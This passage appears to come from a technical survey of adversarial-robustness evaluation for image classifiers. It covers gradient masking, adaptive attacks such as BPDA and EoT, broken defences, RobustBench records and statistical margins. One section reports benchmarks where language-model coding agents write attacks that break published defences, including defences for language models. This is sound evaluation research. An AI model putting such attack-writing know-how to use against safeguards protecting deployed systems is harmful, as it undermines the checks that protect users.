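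A random start between 115 and 131 would succeed here more than a third of the time, but random starts help much less in a real picture with thousands of values. An attacker who has read the code can do better by treating the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged, but only while computing the gradient. The gradient then points upwards, and two steps of 2 bring the value to 127, which the real classifier labels "light". This trick is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

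Rounding is an example of a shattered gradient, one of three common forms of masking.

| Form | Typical cause | Usual response of an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step without a useful slope, such as rounding or JPEG compression | Substitute a smooth step when computing the gradient |
| Random | Fresh noise or random resizing on every run | Average the gradient over many runs |
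| Vanishing | Extremely confident scores, or a long chain of operations that shrinks the gradient | Change the loss, or attack a simpler version of the model |

The averaging in the second row is called expectation over transformation (EoT). If the random parts of the gradient are independent from run to run, averaging 100 runs reduces them to a tenth of their size, leaving the part that all runs share unchanged.

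Gradients can vanish even when nobody has added a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a US ballot. (No voting machine uses these models.) For one filled bubble, a network gave "mark" a score of 49.2 and "blank" a score of −48.6. These scores imply a probability of about 3 in 10⁴³ for "blank", which the computer rounded to zero. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the scores is the list of probabilities minus the list of correct answers:

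$$(1,\,0)-(1,\,0)=(0,\,0).$$

The gradient for the pixels is this result multiplied by the derivatives of all the earlier layers, so it is zero too. A similar bubble with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ for "blank". That is tiny but not zero, which is enough for PGD because it uses only the gradient's sign.

### Masking without an obvious cause

An attacker who reads a model's code can usually spot rounding or noise, but Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, found strong gradient masking in a model that used neither. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, using adversarial training with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The resulting denoiser was fully differentiable and returned images almost unchanged.

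On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy. With the denoiser in front, the same network kept 88%, close to its clean accuracy of 91%. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reduced its accuracy to 75%. Boytsov and colleagues then ran PGD with BPDA, computing the gradient as if the denoiser were absent, and accuracy fell to 0%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 1%, so the full AutoAttack suite would have exposed this model's weakness.

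AutoAttack did not expose the weakness of a defence tested by Boytsov and colleagues, which combined three models with denoisers and selected one at random for each query. This disrupts Square Attack, which depends on comparing the scores from successive queries. With adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack's version for random models, with Square Attack added, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The test used 500 pictures, which is enough for a gap that large. The higher figure is 17 points above the best-known robust accuracy of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench excludes models with random components, but anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on one. Boytsov and colleagues did this themselves without realising that it could fail, and describe the warning the software prints as easy to miss.

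### A history of broken defences

Researchers have been breaking published defences in batches since at least 2017. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defences for language models that look up documents, summarises three of these studies. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and each failed once the attack also targeted the quantity that the detector measured. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking of the three kinds above, and failed against attacks tailored to them. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences with tailored attacks.

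The attackers chose their targets, so these counts are not failure rates for the whole field. The 2018 result is the most informative because its sample came from one conference. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that later analysis showed over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. It also says that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defence as a publishable contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight or more at a time. A defence that does not fit into such a collection may never receive a serious attack.

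Tramèr and colleagues also found, as Boytsov and colleagues note, that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several models whose accuracy was nearly zero under adaptive attack. Like AutoAttack, the adaptive attacks were mostly programs. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), simple algorithms such as PGD break image defences far more effectively than a person changing pictures by hand, and the best approach was usually for a person to write attack code for the specific defence and run it. The person works out which loss to use, which part of the model to replace and how much randomness to average out.

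### Ensemble everything everywhere

A defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan published in 2024, called "Ensemble everything everywhere", is a good recent example, because both sides made mistakes and the corrections are public. The defence makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions, adds noise to each, and passes them together through one network. Small classifiers attached to several layers of the network each score every label. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores:

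1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite label gets 0.
2. For each label, subtract the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each label, sort the layers' values and return the one in a fixed place, which is the third highest in the released code.

With only three layers and two labels, and using the second highest value to keep the example small, it works like this.

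| Layer | Original scores (cat, dog) | After steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 9, 1 | 0, −8 |
| Middle | 3, 2 | 0, −1 |
| Late | 2, 4 | −2, 0 |
| Second highest value | – | 0, −1 |

The answer is "cat". The early layer's great confidence does not give it extra influence, which is the purpose of the rule. But the final gap between the labels is now the middle layer's gap, 3 − 2, so the gradient contains no information about how to change the early or late layer. A small change to the picture can also put a different layer in second place. If the rule averaged the original scores instead, all three layers would contribute to the gradient.

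The original paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. It was also encouraging that cat-like features appear when an attacker starts from a blank picture and changes it without limit to push the model towards "cat". Many robust models behave this way, and the result also suggests that the gradients work. But a model with such gradients is not necessarily robust. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable changes and turned out to have little robustness.

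The researchers trained the defence with its developers' public code. It kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, so they had reproduced a high score before trying to lower it. They then plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface full of spikes, where a search that follows the slope soon gets stuck. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother, so most of the spikes came from the randomness.

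CrossMax was the other part of the defence suspected of hiding the gradient. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, attacks worked much better. This could have meant that CrossMax made the model robust, or that it only hid the gradient. To find out which, they tested the full defence on images that had fooled the averaging version. Many fooled it too, so the full defence had adversarial examples all along, and CrossMax had kept the attack from finding them.

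The final attack added one known technique after another. All figures are accuracies on 100 test pictures at 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on the version with a plain average, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EoT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
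| With more averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

With only 100 pictures and an accuracy of 11%, the choice of pictures alone gives a standard error of about 3 points. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10 is not in doubt.

### An attack that broke its own rules

Those are the corrected results. An earlier version of the paper, by four of the same researchers, reported that the defence had almost no robustness. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks*, Fort (2025) says he could not reproduce this with his own code, which tracked the size of every change. He then examined the attackers' code and found that its changes exceeded the budget.

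The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code kept every pixel value within 8/255 of the round's starting picture. But it started each new round from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the largest change grew from 8/255 after one round to about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Fort shows one picture from the attack with a change of 83/255, which is plainly visible.

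One line of code makes the difference. With *x* for the original picture, *x*⁽ʳ⁾ for the result of round *r* and Π for the projection, the code had

$$x^{(r+1)}=\Pi_{x^{(r)},\,\varepsilon}(\cdots)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad x^{(r+1)}=\Pi_{x,\,\varepsilon}(\cdots).$$

Fort reported the bug in December 2024. Zhang agreed the same day, and Tramèr, the senior researcher, apologised publicly two days later. The revised paper contains corrected results, a note thanking Fort for finding the error, and an independent evaluation by Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had developed the adapted APGD. The new PGD attack saves its pictures, and a separate script tests them on the original defence.

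An attack may leave the budget during its search, as long as the final picture is inside it. The adapted APGD deliberately searches within three times the budget for the first 30% of its steps, twice the budget for the next 30%, and the real budget for the rest. This helps it find promising directions early. The mistake was measuring from the wrong picture and never returning to the real budget.

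Fort was right about the bug and that the first paper's near-zero figure was wrong. He also maintains that the defence keeps meaningful robustness. With a stronger model that combined all 54 layers of its network, he measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under adaptive attacks that stayed within the budget. The result is compatible with the 13.6% because the models differ. But his figure is only an upper bound from his own attack, and Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models because they were not public. Even if the figure holds, it is less than half of the 48% the original paper claimed.

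He also argues that successful attacks can change what people see in the picture. At a lecture in November 2024 he showed the audience two altered pictures and a short list of possible labels. Most people called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the model had. If this happens often, some of the model's apparent errors are not errors. But two pictures cannot show how often it happens, and a short list of labels makes agreement more likely. For the defence's AutoAttack score of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 to be accurate, about two-thirds of the pictures that the adaptive attack turned from right to wrong would have to look to people like what the model called them. Zhang and colleagues found clearly interpretable changes in some of their pictures but not in others.

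Even with the bug corrected, they were right on the main point, that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated this defence's robustness. The attack that revealed this used only published techniques.

### Checks that software can run

Most people who test a defence will not spend weeks studying it, but they can at least use several simple checks to detect that their attack has failed. A benchmark could run these checks automatically with every evaluation.

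The easiest check is to remove the limit on the size of the perturbation, which must bring accuracy to zero on a defended model just as on an ordinary one. Mahmood and colleagues found that, with effectively no limit, one of their ballot-reading networks still had 16.6% accuracy under a version of PGD with momentum and 64.4% under APGD, which is normally the stronger attack. They then replaced the usual loss with the difference between the two labels' scores, which does not vanish when the model is very confident. The table gives accuracy under APGD for two networks of the same type, one of which was also trained on borderline marks.

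| Training data and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks, usual loss | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only, usual loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only, score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The first row also fails a second check, because accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the attacker gets more freedom. In the last two rows, the usual loss clearly did not work on the network, yet its 100% at 8/255 agrees with the result from the better loss. A failed check means the score is unsupported, but the model may or may not be weak.

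Accuracy should not rise when the attack runs for more steps. If it does, there is a bug or a very erratic search. If accuracy keeps falling, the search has not finished, and the tester should add steps until the result settles. The ensemble defence would have failed this test. Plain PGD with 500 steps cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.0%, almost 8 points lower than AutoAttack did, although AutoAttack is normally much stronger. Zhang and colleagues think the extra steps helped to overcome the randomness. Testers should also average more gradients per step until the result settles. On Zhang and colleagues' sample, using more than 100 brought no consistent improvement.

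Comparing attacks with and without gradients can also help. RobustBench's warning flag does this with Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues used a version of PGD that estimates the gradient from the model's scores. An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 53% accuracy under this cruder attack and 42% under normal PGD, as expected. The ResNet-18 with a denoiser kept only 5% under the cruder attack but 88% under normal PGD. A tool can also count how often the gradient is exactly zero. On the ballot network trained only on clear marks, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 clear bubbles tested.

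Zimmermann and colleagues devised a more elaborate check, which plants adversarial examples and tests whether the attack finds them. The tester keeps all of the defended model except its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into labels. For each test picture, the tester picks another picture within the budget and trains a new last layer to give the two different labels, so the test picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The tester also adjusts the new layer so that random guessing will not easily find one, and then runs the attack from the original evaluation. If the attack finds nothing for a picture, it has missed an adversarial example that is known to exist.

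When Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the ensemble defence's original evaluation, the attack passed on only 60% of the pictures and missed a known adversarial example on the rest. That was enough to reject the evaluation before anyone had built a better attack. But researchers can't use the pass rate to correct the published score, because planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. For the same reason, a perfect result would not prove that the attack is strong enough.

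In 2022, Pintor and colleagues proposed a set of indicators for similar problems. Each one corresponds to a particular way an attack can fail, such as unusable gradients or a search that stops too early. A warning therefore suggests what to repair, which is more helpful to a developer than a single pass or fail, although none of these checks repairs the attack.

### Can adaptive testing be standardised?

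An adaptive attack is by definition different for every defence, which makes scores hard to compare. If an expert spends a month attacking one defence and an afternoon attacking another, the second may score higher only because it was attacked less thoroughly. A leaderboard could require the same effort for every defence, but expert effort is expensive and hard to measure.

The case for standardising the method is stronger. Zhang and colleagues say that breaking a defence no longer takes new research ideas, only rigorous application of known techniques until the defence fails or the techniques run out. A benchmark could require evaluators to replace each unusual component in turn, transfer the resulting adversarial examples to the full model, average over any randomness, try several losses, and run the automatic checks. This procedure would have been enough for the ensemble defence. It might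 miss a new kind of masking, and someone would still have to decide which components are unusual and what to replace them with.

Language models could take over that work. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well they write the attacks. To collect real defences, its developers started with 612,495 papers from a preprint server. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000, and a language model picked out 1,652 that might describe defences. From these, the developers selected by hand 211 papers that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, often because it needed outdated libraries. The 46 papers with working code yielded 51 implementations. For comparison, the benchmark includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published ideas in short, clean code for students.

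An attack counts as successful if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. In March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most defences in the real code, 11 of 51 (21%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the most in the teaching versions, 18 of 24 (75%). The agents worked through four tasks in order, and the counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the real code show at which tasks it failed.

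| Task | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on a picture and get its scores | 31 |
| Compute a usable gradient | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 11 |

The largest share of failures came before the attack began. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that it does not have. Much of the 21% therefore reflects trouble with old research code. Masking mattered at the later stages, where an agent often had a gradient that did not help the attack and failed to find a way around it. Against the ensemble defence, for example, the best agent reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, while people using known techniques reduced a similar model's accuracy to about 11%.

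The scoring rule also limits how high the success rate can go. The 51 implementations include adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so even an attack as good as AutoAttack would count as a failure against it. A 21% success rate across all the defences is therefore a higher rate among the breakable ones, though nobody knows how many of the 51 an ideal attacker could break.

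Newer models did better within months. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the teaching versions. All the agents together broke 37% and 87%. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably break considerably more. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* found that coding assistants can also read the code of defences for language models and write attacks that raise the success rate by up to 50–60%.

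The agents of March 2025 cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a leaderboard's maintainers could already afford to run several on every new entry and repeat the runs when better models appear. A separate script can check the saved pictures, so the maintainers would not have to rely on an agent's account of its own success. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* publishes the logs of the earlier runs, and maintainers could do the same. When an agent fails, readers could see from the log whether it tried a serious attack or spent its time on an old version of TensorFlow.

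## Reference defences and what a rising score shows

A researcher can publish a defence as a written description, training code or trained weights (the parameter values that training produced). Only the weights let others attack the same model that received the score.

Retraining does not reliably reproduce that model. DEEPSEC implemented PGD adversarial training incorrectly, and *AutoAdvExBench* reports that most published defence code would not run. Even working code may not be enough. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters …*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) retrained several published networks with what they describe as exactly the same settings and got lower scores, for reasons they could not identify. Their WideResNet-28-10 (depth 28, width 10), trained with 20 million synthetic images, had 64.40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, while RobustBench lists 67.31% for the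 same architecture and number of synthetic images. They call such gaps minor, but this one, at 2.9 points, is larger than the gap between the leaderboard's first and fourth entries.

Retraining the best models also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their strongest CIFAR-10 network. At the speed they assume for a top graphics processor, one processor would need about four weeks, so few people would retrain the network just to try out an attack.

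Attack designers also need varied targets. According to Croce and colleagues, designers usually practised on the same two CIFAR-10 networks, one from Mądry and colleagues and one trained with TRADES. Two networks are too few to predict how an attack will do on others. FAB, for example, does well on the Mądry network but never fooled the k-winners-take-all model.

### What the model zoo supplies

To load a network from RobustBench's model zoo, a user gives its name, a dataset and a threat model, and the library downloads the weights and returns a working classifier. One more line of code runs AutoAttack on it. The maintainers have already done the tedious work of reproducing each network's details. Croce and colleagues explain that a published network may depart slightly from the standard architecture or rescale brightness values in its own way, and a tester who overlooks this is testing a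 different model.

The zoo had more than 80 models when it was described, and storing them cost two dollars a month. It did not cover the whole leaderboard, because developers may keep their weights private. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, it held 39 models while the leaderboard listed 63. Some of the models' licences rule out commercial use.

With many models in one format, researchers can look for patterns that a single defence would not reveal. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-robust networks are underconfident. On average, their confidence was off by 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tests 17 of the zoo's ImageNet models on the same 1,000 pictures. It leaves out three models that reuse the weights of other networks in the study, because including them would count those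 networks twice.

### Does the format favour some defences?

A shared loader suits some defences better than others. The zoo started with PyTorch models only, and the leaderboard's rules exclude defences that use random components or optimisation loops, so researchers who want a place on the list have a reason to choose methods that fit. Croce and colleagues concede that their restrictions could discourage some lines of research, but consider them unavoidable until someone can test the excluded models reliably.

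The loader is the smaller part of this problem, since it needs little more than a function that turns pictures into label scores. Every model in the early zoo was a variant of ResNet or WideResNet, but the leaderboard now includes vision transformers and mixtures of two networks. Stalder and colleagues propose a defence that adds random noise to the picture and then smooths it with a filter that preserves edges. It would load easily, and only the rule against randomness keeps it out. A zoo could host such models without ranking them, so that attackers could work on them without unreliable scores appearing on the leaderboard.

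### The best score since 2018

The table gives the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 at the end of each year, according to RobustBench. It leaves out models whose score another attack later reduced by more than a few hundredths of a point.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Network | Additional training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real |
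| 2020 | 65.88% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| 2021 | 66.58% | WideResNet-70-16 | Real |
| 2022 | 66.58% | No new record | – |
| 2023 | 71.07% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic |

Papers from 2026 disagree about which model leads. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack score and names a MeanSparse model with 75.28%, but that model's best-known accuracy is 73.10%. The network from Bartoldson and colleagues therefore leads with 73.71%, and Stalder and colleagues also treat it as the record. In July 2026 Bunzel found no model newer than 2024 on RobustBench, so the record has stood for two years on a rarely updated list.

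Two papers from June 2026 report higher scores, but neither has beaten the record. Stalder and colleagues' best model scored 74.32% under standard AutoAttack and 73.00% under the version that averages gradients over the random noise. The lower figure is the one that counts, and they rank their own model third overall. They suspect that gradient masking explains part of the improvement.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of several published networks and fine-tuned only the new part. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4% under an attack that Wang designed for this defence. The original network's RobustBench score is 73.71%, about 0.4 points lower than in Wang's test, so the 76.4% is not directly comparable with RobustBench scores. The new layer also compares each picture with class averages computed from the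 other pictures in the batch. The answer for one picture can therefore depend on the rest of the batch, which the usual definition of robust accuracy does not allow for.

### Where the thirty points came from

The record rose by 29.7 points in six years. Some RobustBench entries share a network or come from the same paper, so comparing them can roughly separate the causes of the rise.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy | Gain |
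|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no additional pictures | 44.04% to 58.04% | 14.0 points |
| Network size, from PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-106-16 | Same paper, 1 million synthetic pictures | 56.66% to 64.64% | 8.0 points |
| Additional real pictures | Same paper, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% to 65.88% | 8.7 points |

These gains do not give a full explanation, because the size of each depends on the other conditions. For example, a larger network may gain more from extra data than a smaller one. The first row may also include the effect of extra computing, since the leaderboard does not record training time.

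Still, the table shows that better training alone accounts for a large part of the rise, though not all of it. The best model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 pictures has 58.09% robust accuracy. Every model that scores higher used additional pictures, but the leaderboard's "extra data" column doesn't count synthetic ones, presumably because the picture generators learned from CIFAR-10 itself. Filtering by that column therefore groups the leader, which trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, with models that had no additional pictures.

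The quality of synthetic pictures matters as well as their number. A WideResNet-28-10 from 2021 reached 63.44% with 100 million synthetic pictures, and one from 2023 reached 67.31% with 20 million from a better generator. Pan and Yao, who developed the FastAT Benchmark, warn that such large synthetic sets may blur the boundary between training and test pictures and so inflate the scores. They cite their own earlier paper but do not say how large the effect is.

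Bartoldson and colleagues studied size, data and computing together. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow, but *E* stays the same no matter how large both become. Poorer synthetic pictures raise *B* and *E*, so adding more pictures cannot fully make up for their low quality. For good synthetic pictures, the formula implies that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the network about 3 times larger and use about 3.3 times as many pictures.

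By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same total computing. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. Reaching 73.71% took a bigger computing budget. Further progress by this route looks impractical, as they estimate that reaching the ceiling near 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, hundreds of millions of times what the leading model needed.

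Better methods can still help when synthetic data is plentiful. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses the generator's internal features, as well as its images, to guide the classifier's training. On ImageNet, this raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.34% to 56.42%, and its clean accuracy also rose.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Comparing entries after the fact cannot replace a controlled experiment. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports one on fast adversarial training, which usually saves time by making each training attack with a single gradient step. This method risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness during training while its clean accuracy stays high.

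They implemented more than twenty methods in one code base and ran each one three times. On the two CIFAR datasets, every method trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs without extra images. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
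| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 s |
| PGD training without weight averaging | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 2,121 s |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 s |

The best fast methods came within half a point of the best PGD training while using about 40% of the training time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the fast method LIET scored slightly higher than PGD training, 19.88% against 19.77%, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

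The two PGD rows are the most instructive. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses it as the final model, which takes almost no extra time. With it, robust accuracy was 6.2 points higher. A paper that compared LIET with PGD training without averaging could report an improvement of 5.7 points, when LIET is really half a point behind a properly trained baseline. (Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging and label smoothing, another training aid, to every method, which cannot be true of a row without averaging. If that row also lacked label smoothing, averaging does not deserve all the credit.)

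The choice of attack also affects the ranking. LIET ranks first under PGD, but PGD training with averaging ranks first under AutoAttack, and SSAT scores 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. ELLE's very large spread is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%, in which case an inventor who ran it only once would probably have got a respectable result.

Pan and Yao helped to invent LIET and programmed its competitors themselves, so an error like the one in DEEPSEC's adversarial training could affect the ranking. Their code is public, so the inventors of the other methods can check it. Fixed settings may also suit some methods better than others. NuAT was second on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, far behind LIET's 26.64%, and the experiment does not show whether the method or the shared settings were responsible. The results are also for a small network trained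 without extra data, so we cannot infer from them which method would be best at the leader's scale.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A rising robust score also doesn't show how much accuracy the model has lost on unaltered pictures. For VanillaBench, Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with several sets of ordinary models. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

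| Data and norm | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same or a similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |

The robust models are the same in every column, and only the baseline changes. The best ordinary model on CIFAR-100 has 96.08% clean accuracy, but an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture for robust models, has 80.75%. Someone who compares a robust WideResNet-28-10 with the best ordinary model counts the 15-point gap between the two ordinary models as accuracy lost to robustness, even though adversarial training didn't cause it.

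The right baseline depends on the decision. A company choosing between products should compare with the best ordinary model it could use instead. By that comparison, the leading CIFAR-10 network has a clean error rate of 6.3%, against 0.5% for the ordinary model, so it makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. A researcher who wants to know what adversarial training does to a network needs the matched comparison.

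But the matches are imperfect. Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture of 94 of the 184 matched models, so he used a related one. WideResNet-70-16, for example, is paired with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points, but that average covers just 10 of the 38 models. The matched figures may also understate the loss of accuracy from robust training, because many robust models trained on millions of additional pictures and their ordinary counterparts generally did not.

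Bunzel's attempt to filter out ordinary models with extra training data is less convincing. His best ImageNet figure is 91.0% with or without the filter. That figure belongs to CoCa, which was trained on a vast collection of captioned pictures before being adapted to ImageNet, so the filter evidently missed this model.

### How big a difference has to be

Even a perfect attack would give a slightly different score on a different set of test pictures. If a model has accuracy *p* on *N* randomly chosen pictures, the usual 95% margin is

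$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a score of 70% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.9 points either way. For a score of 11% on 100 pictures, as in the test that broke the ensemble defence, it is about 6 points. AutoAttack's random choices add very little. When Croce and colleagues repeated the test with four random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.018 points for each of the four models they tried.

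The top two CIFAR-10 models have 73.71% and 73.10% best-known accuracy, a difference of 61 pictures. Both were tested on the same 10,000 pictures, and a picture that is hard for one model, such as a blurry bird, tends to be hard for the other. Most of the luck in the choice of pictures therefore affects both scores equally and cancels when we subtract. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 10,000 pictures, the margin on the difference would be about 1.2 points, too large to tell which model was better.

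Only the pictures on which the models differ affect the comparison. Let *b* be the number that only the first model gets right under attack, and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, and its margin is

$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}.$$

Suppose *b* is 181 and *c* is 120. The difference is still 0.61 points, but the margin is now only 0.34, so the first model's lead is unlikely to be luck. A lead of 61 pictures exceeds the margin as long as the models differ on fewer than about 970. These two probably differ on fewer than that, since one is built on the other, but the leaderboard lists only totals. Anyone with both sets of weights could check by running the attacks and saving the result for each picture.

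Some differences are too small to be significant even with pairing. Among the ImageNet models re-tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a WideResNet-50-2 has 42.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and a small vision transformer has 43.1%. On 1,000 pictures, that is a difference of seven. It would be significant only if the two networks differed on at most 12 pictures, which is unlikely for such different designs.

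All these margins apply to particular trained models. Comparing training methods also requires allowing for variation between training runs. In the FastAT Benchmark, this variation was 0.15 points for PGD training with weight averaging and 5.33 points for a method called FGSM-RS. RobustBench normally has one trained network per entry. Stalder and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the training of their large networks, so nobody knows how much their 73.00% would change with another random seed.

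## Human judgement of which changes count

Every score so far counts a model's answer to an altered picture as an error if it differs from the original label. That is fair only if people would still give the altered picture that label.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write *O*(*x*) for the label that people would give a picture *x*. A model *f* makes a real error on an altered picture *x*+δ if *f*(*x*+δ) differs from *O*(*x*+δ). An attack may try thousands of changes per picture, so nobody can ask people about each one. Benchmarks instead assume that

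$$\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;O(x+\delta)=O(x).$$

The perturbation budget stands in for human judgement of which changes count. If it forbids changes that people would hardly notice, the test misses real failures. It may also allow changes that alter what people see, and the test then counts reasonable answers as errors.

### Harmless changes outside the budget

Few viewers would notice if a photograph of a white fence against a black background were shifted one pixel to the right. But some pixels along the fence's edges would change from black to white or from white to black, which is the largest possible ℓ∞ change. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the one-pixel shift as an example of a change that is subtle to people but usually large in any norm.

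In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured how much two small images, one of a dog and one of a horse, changed when other researchers rotated and shifted them slightly. People still see a dog and a horse, but a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed. The ℓ∞ distance from the original was at least 0.87 of the brightness range, about 28 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, about 32 times the usual budget.

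Training within the budget does not make a model robust to such changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts. A high score at 8/255 is therefore no evidence that a model can handle images from a slightly tilted camera.

### Small changes that alter what people see

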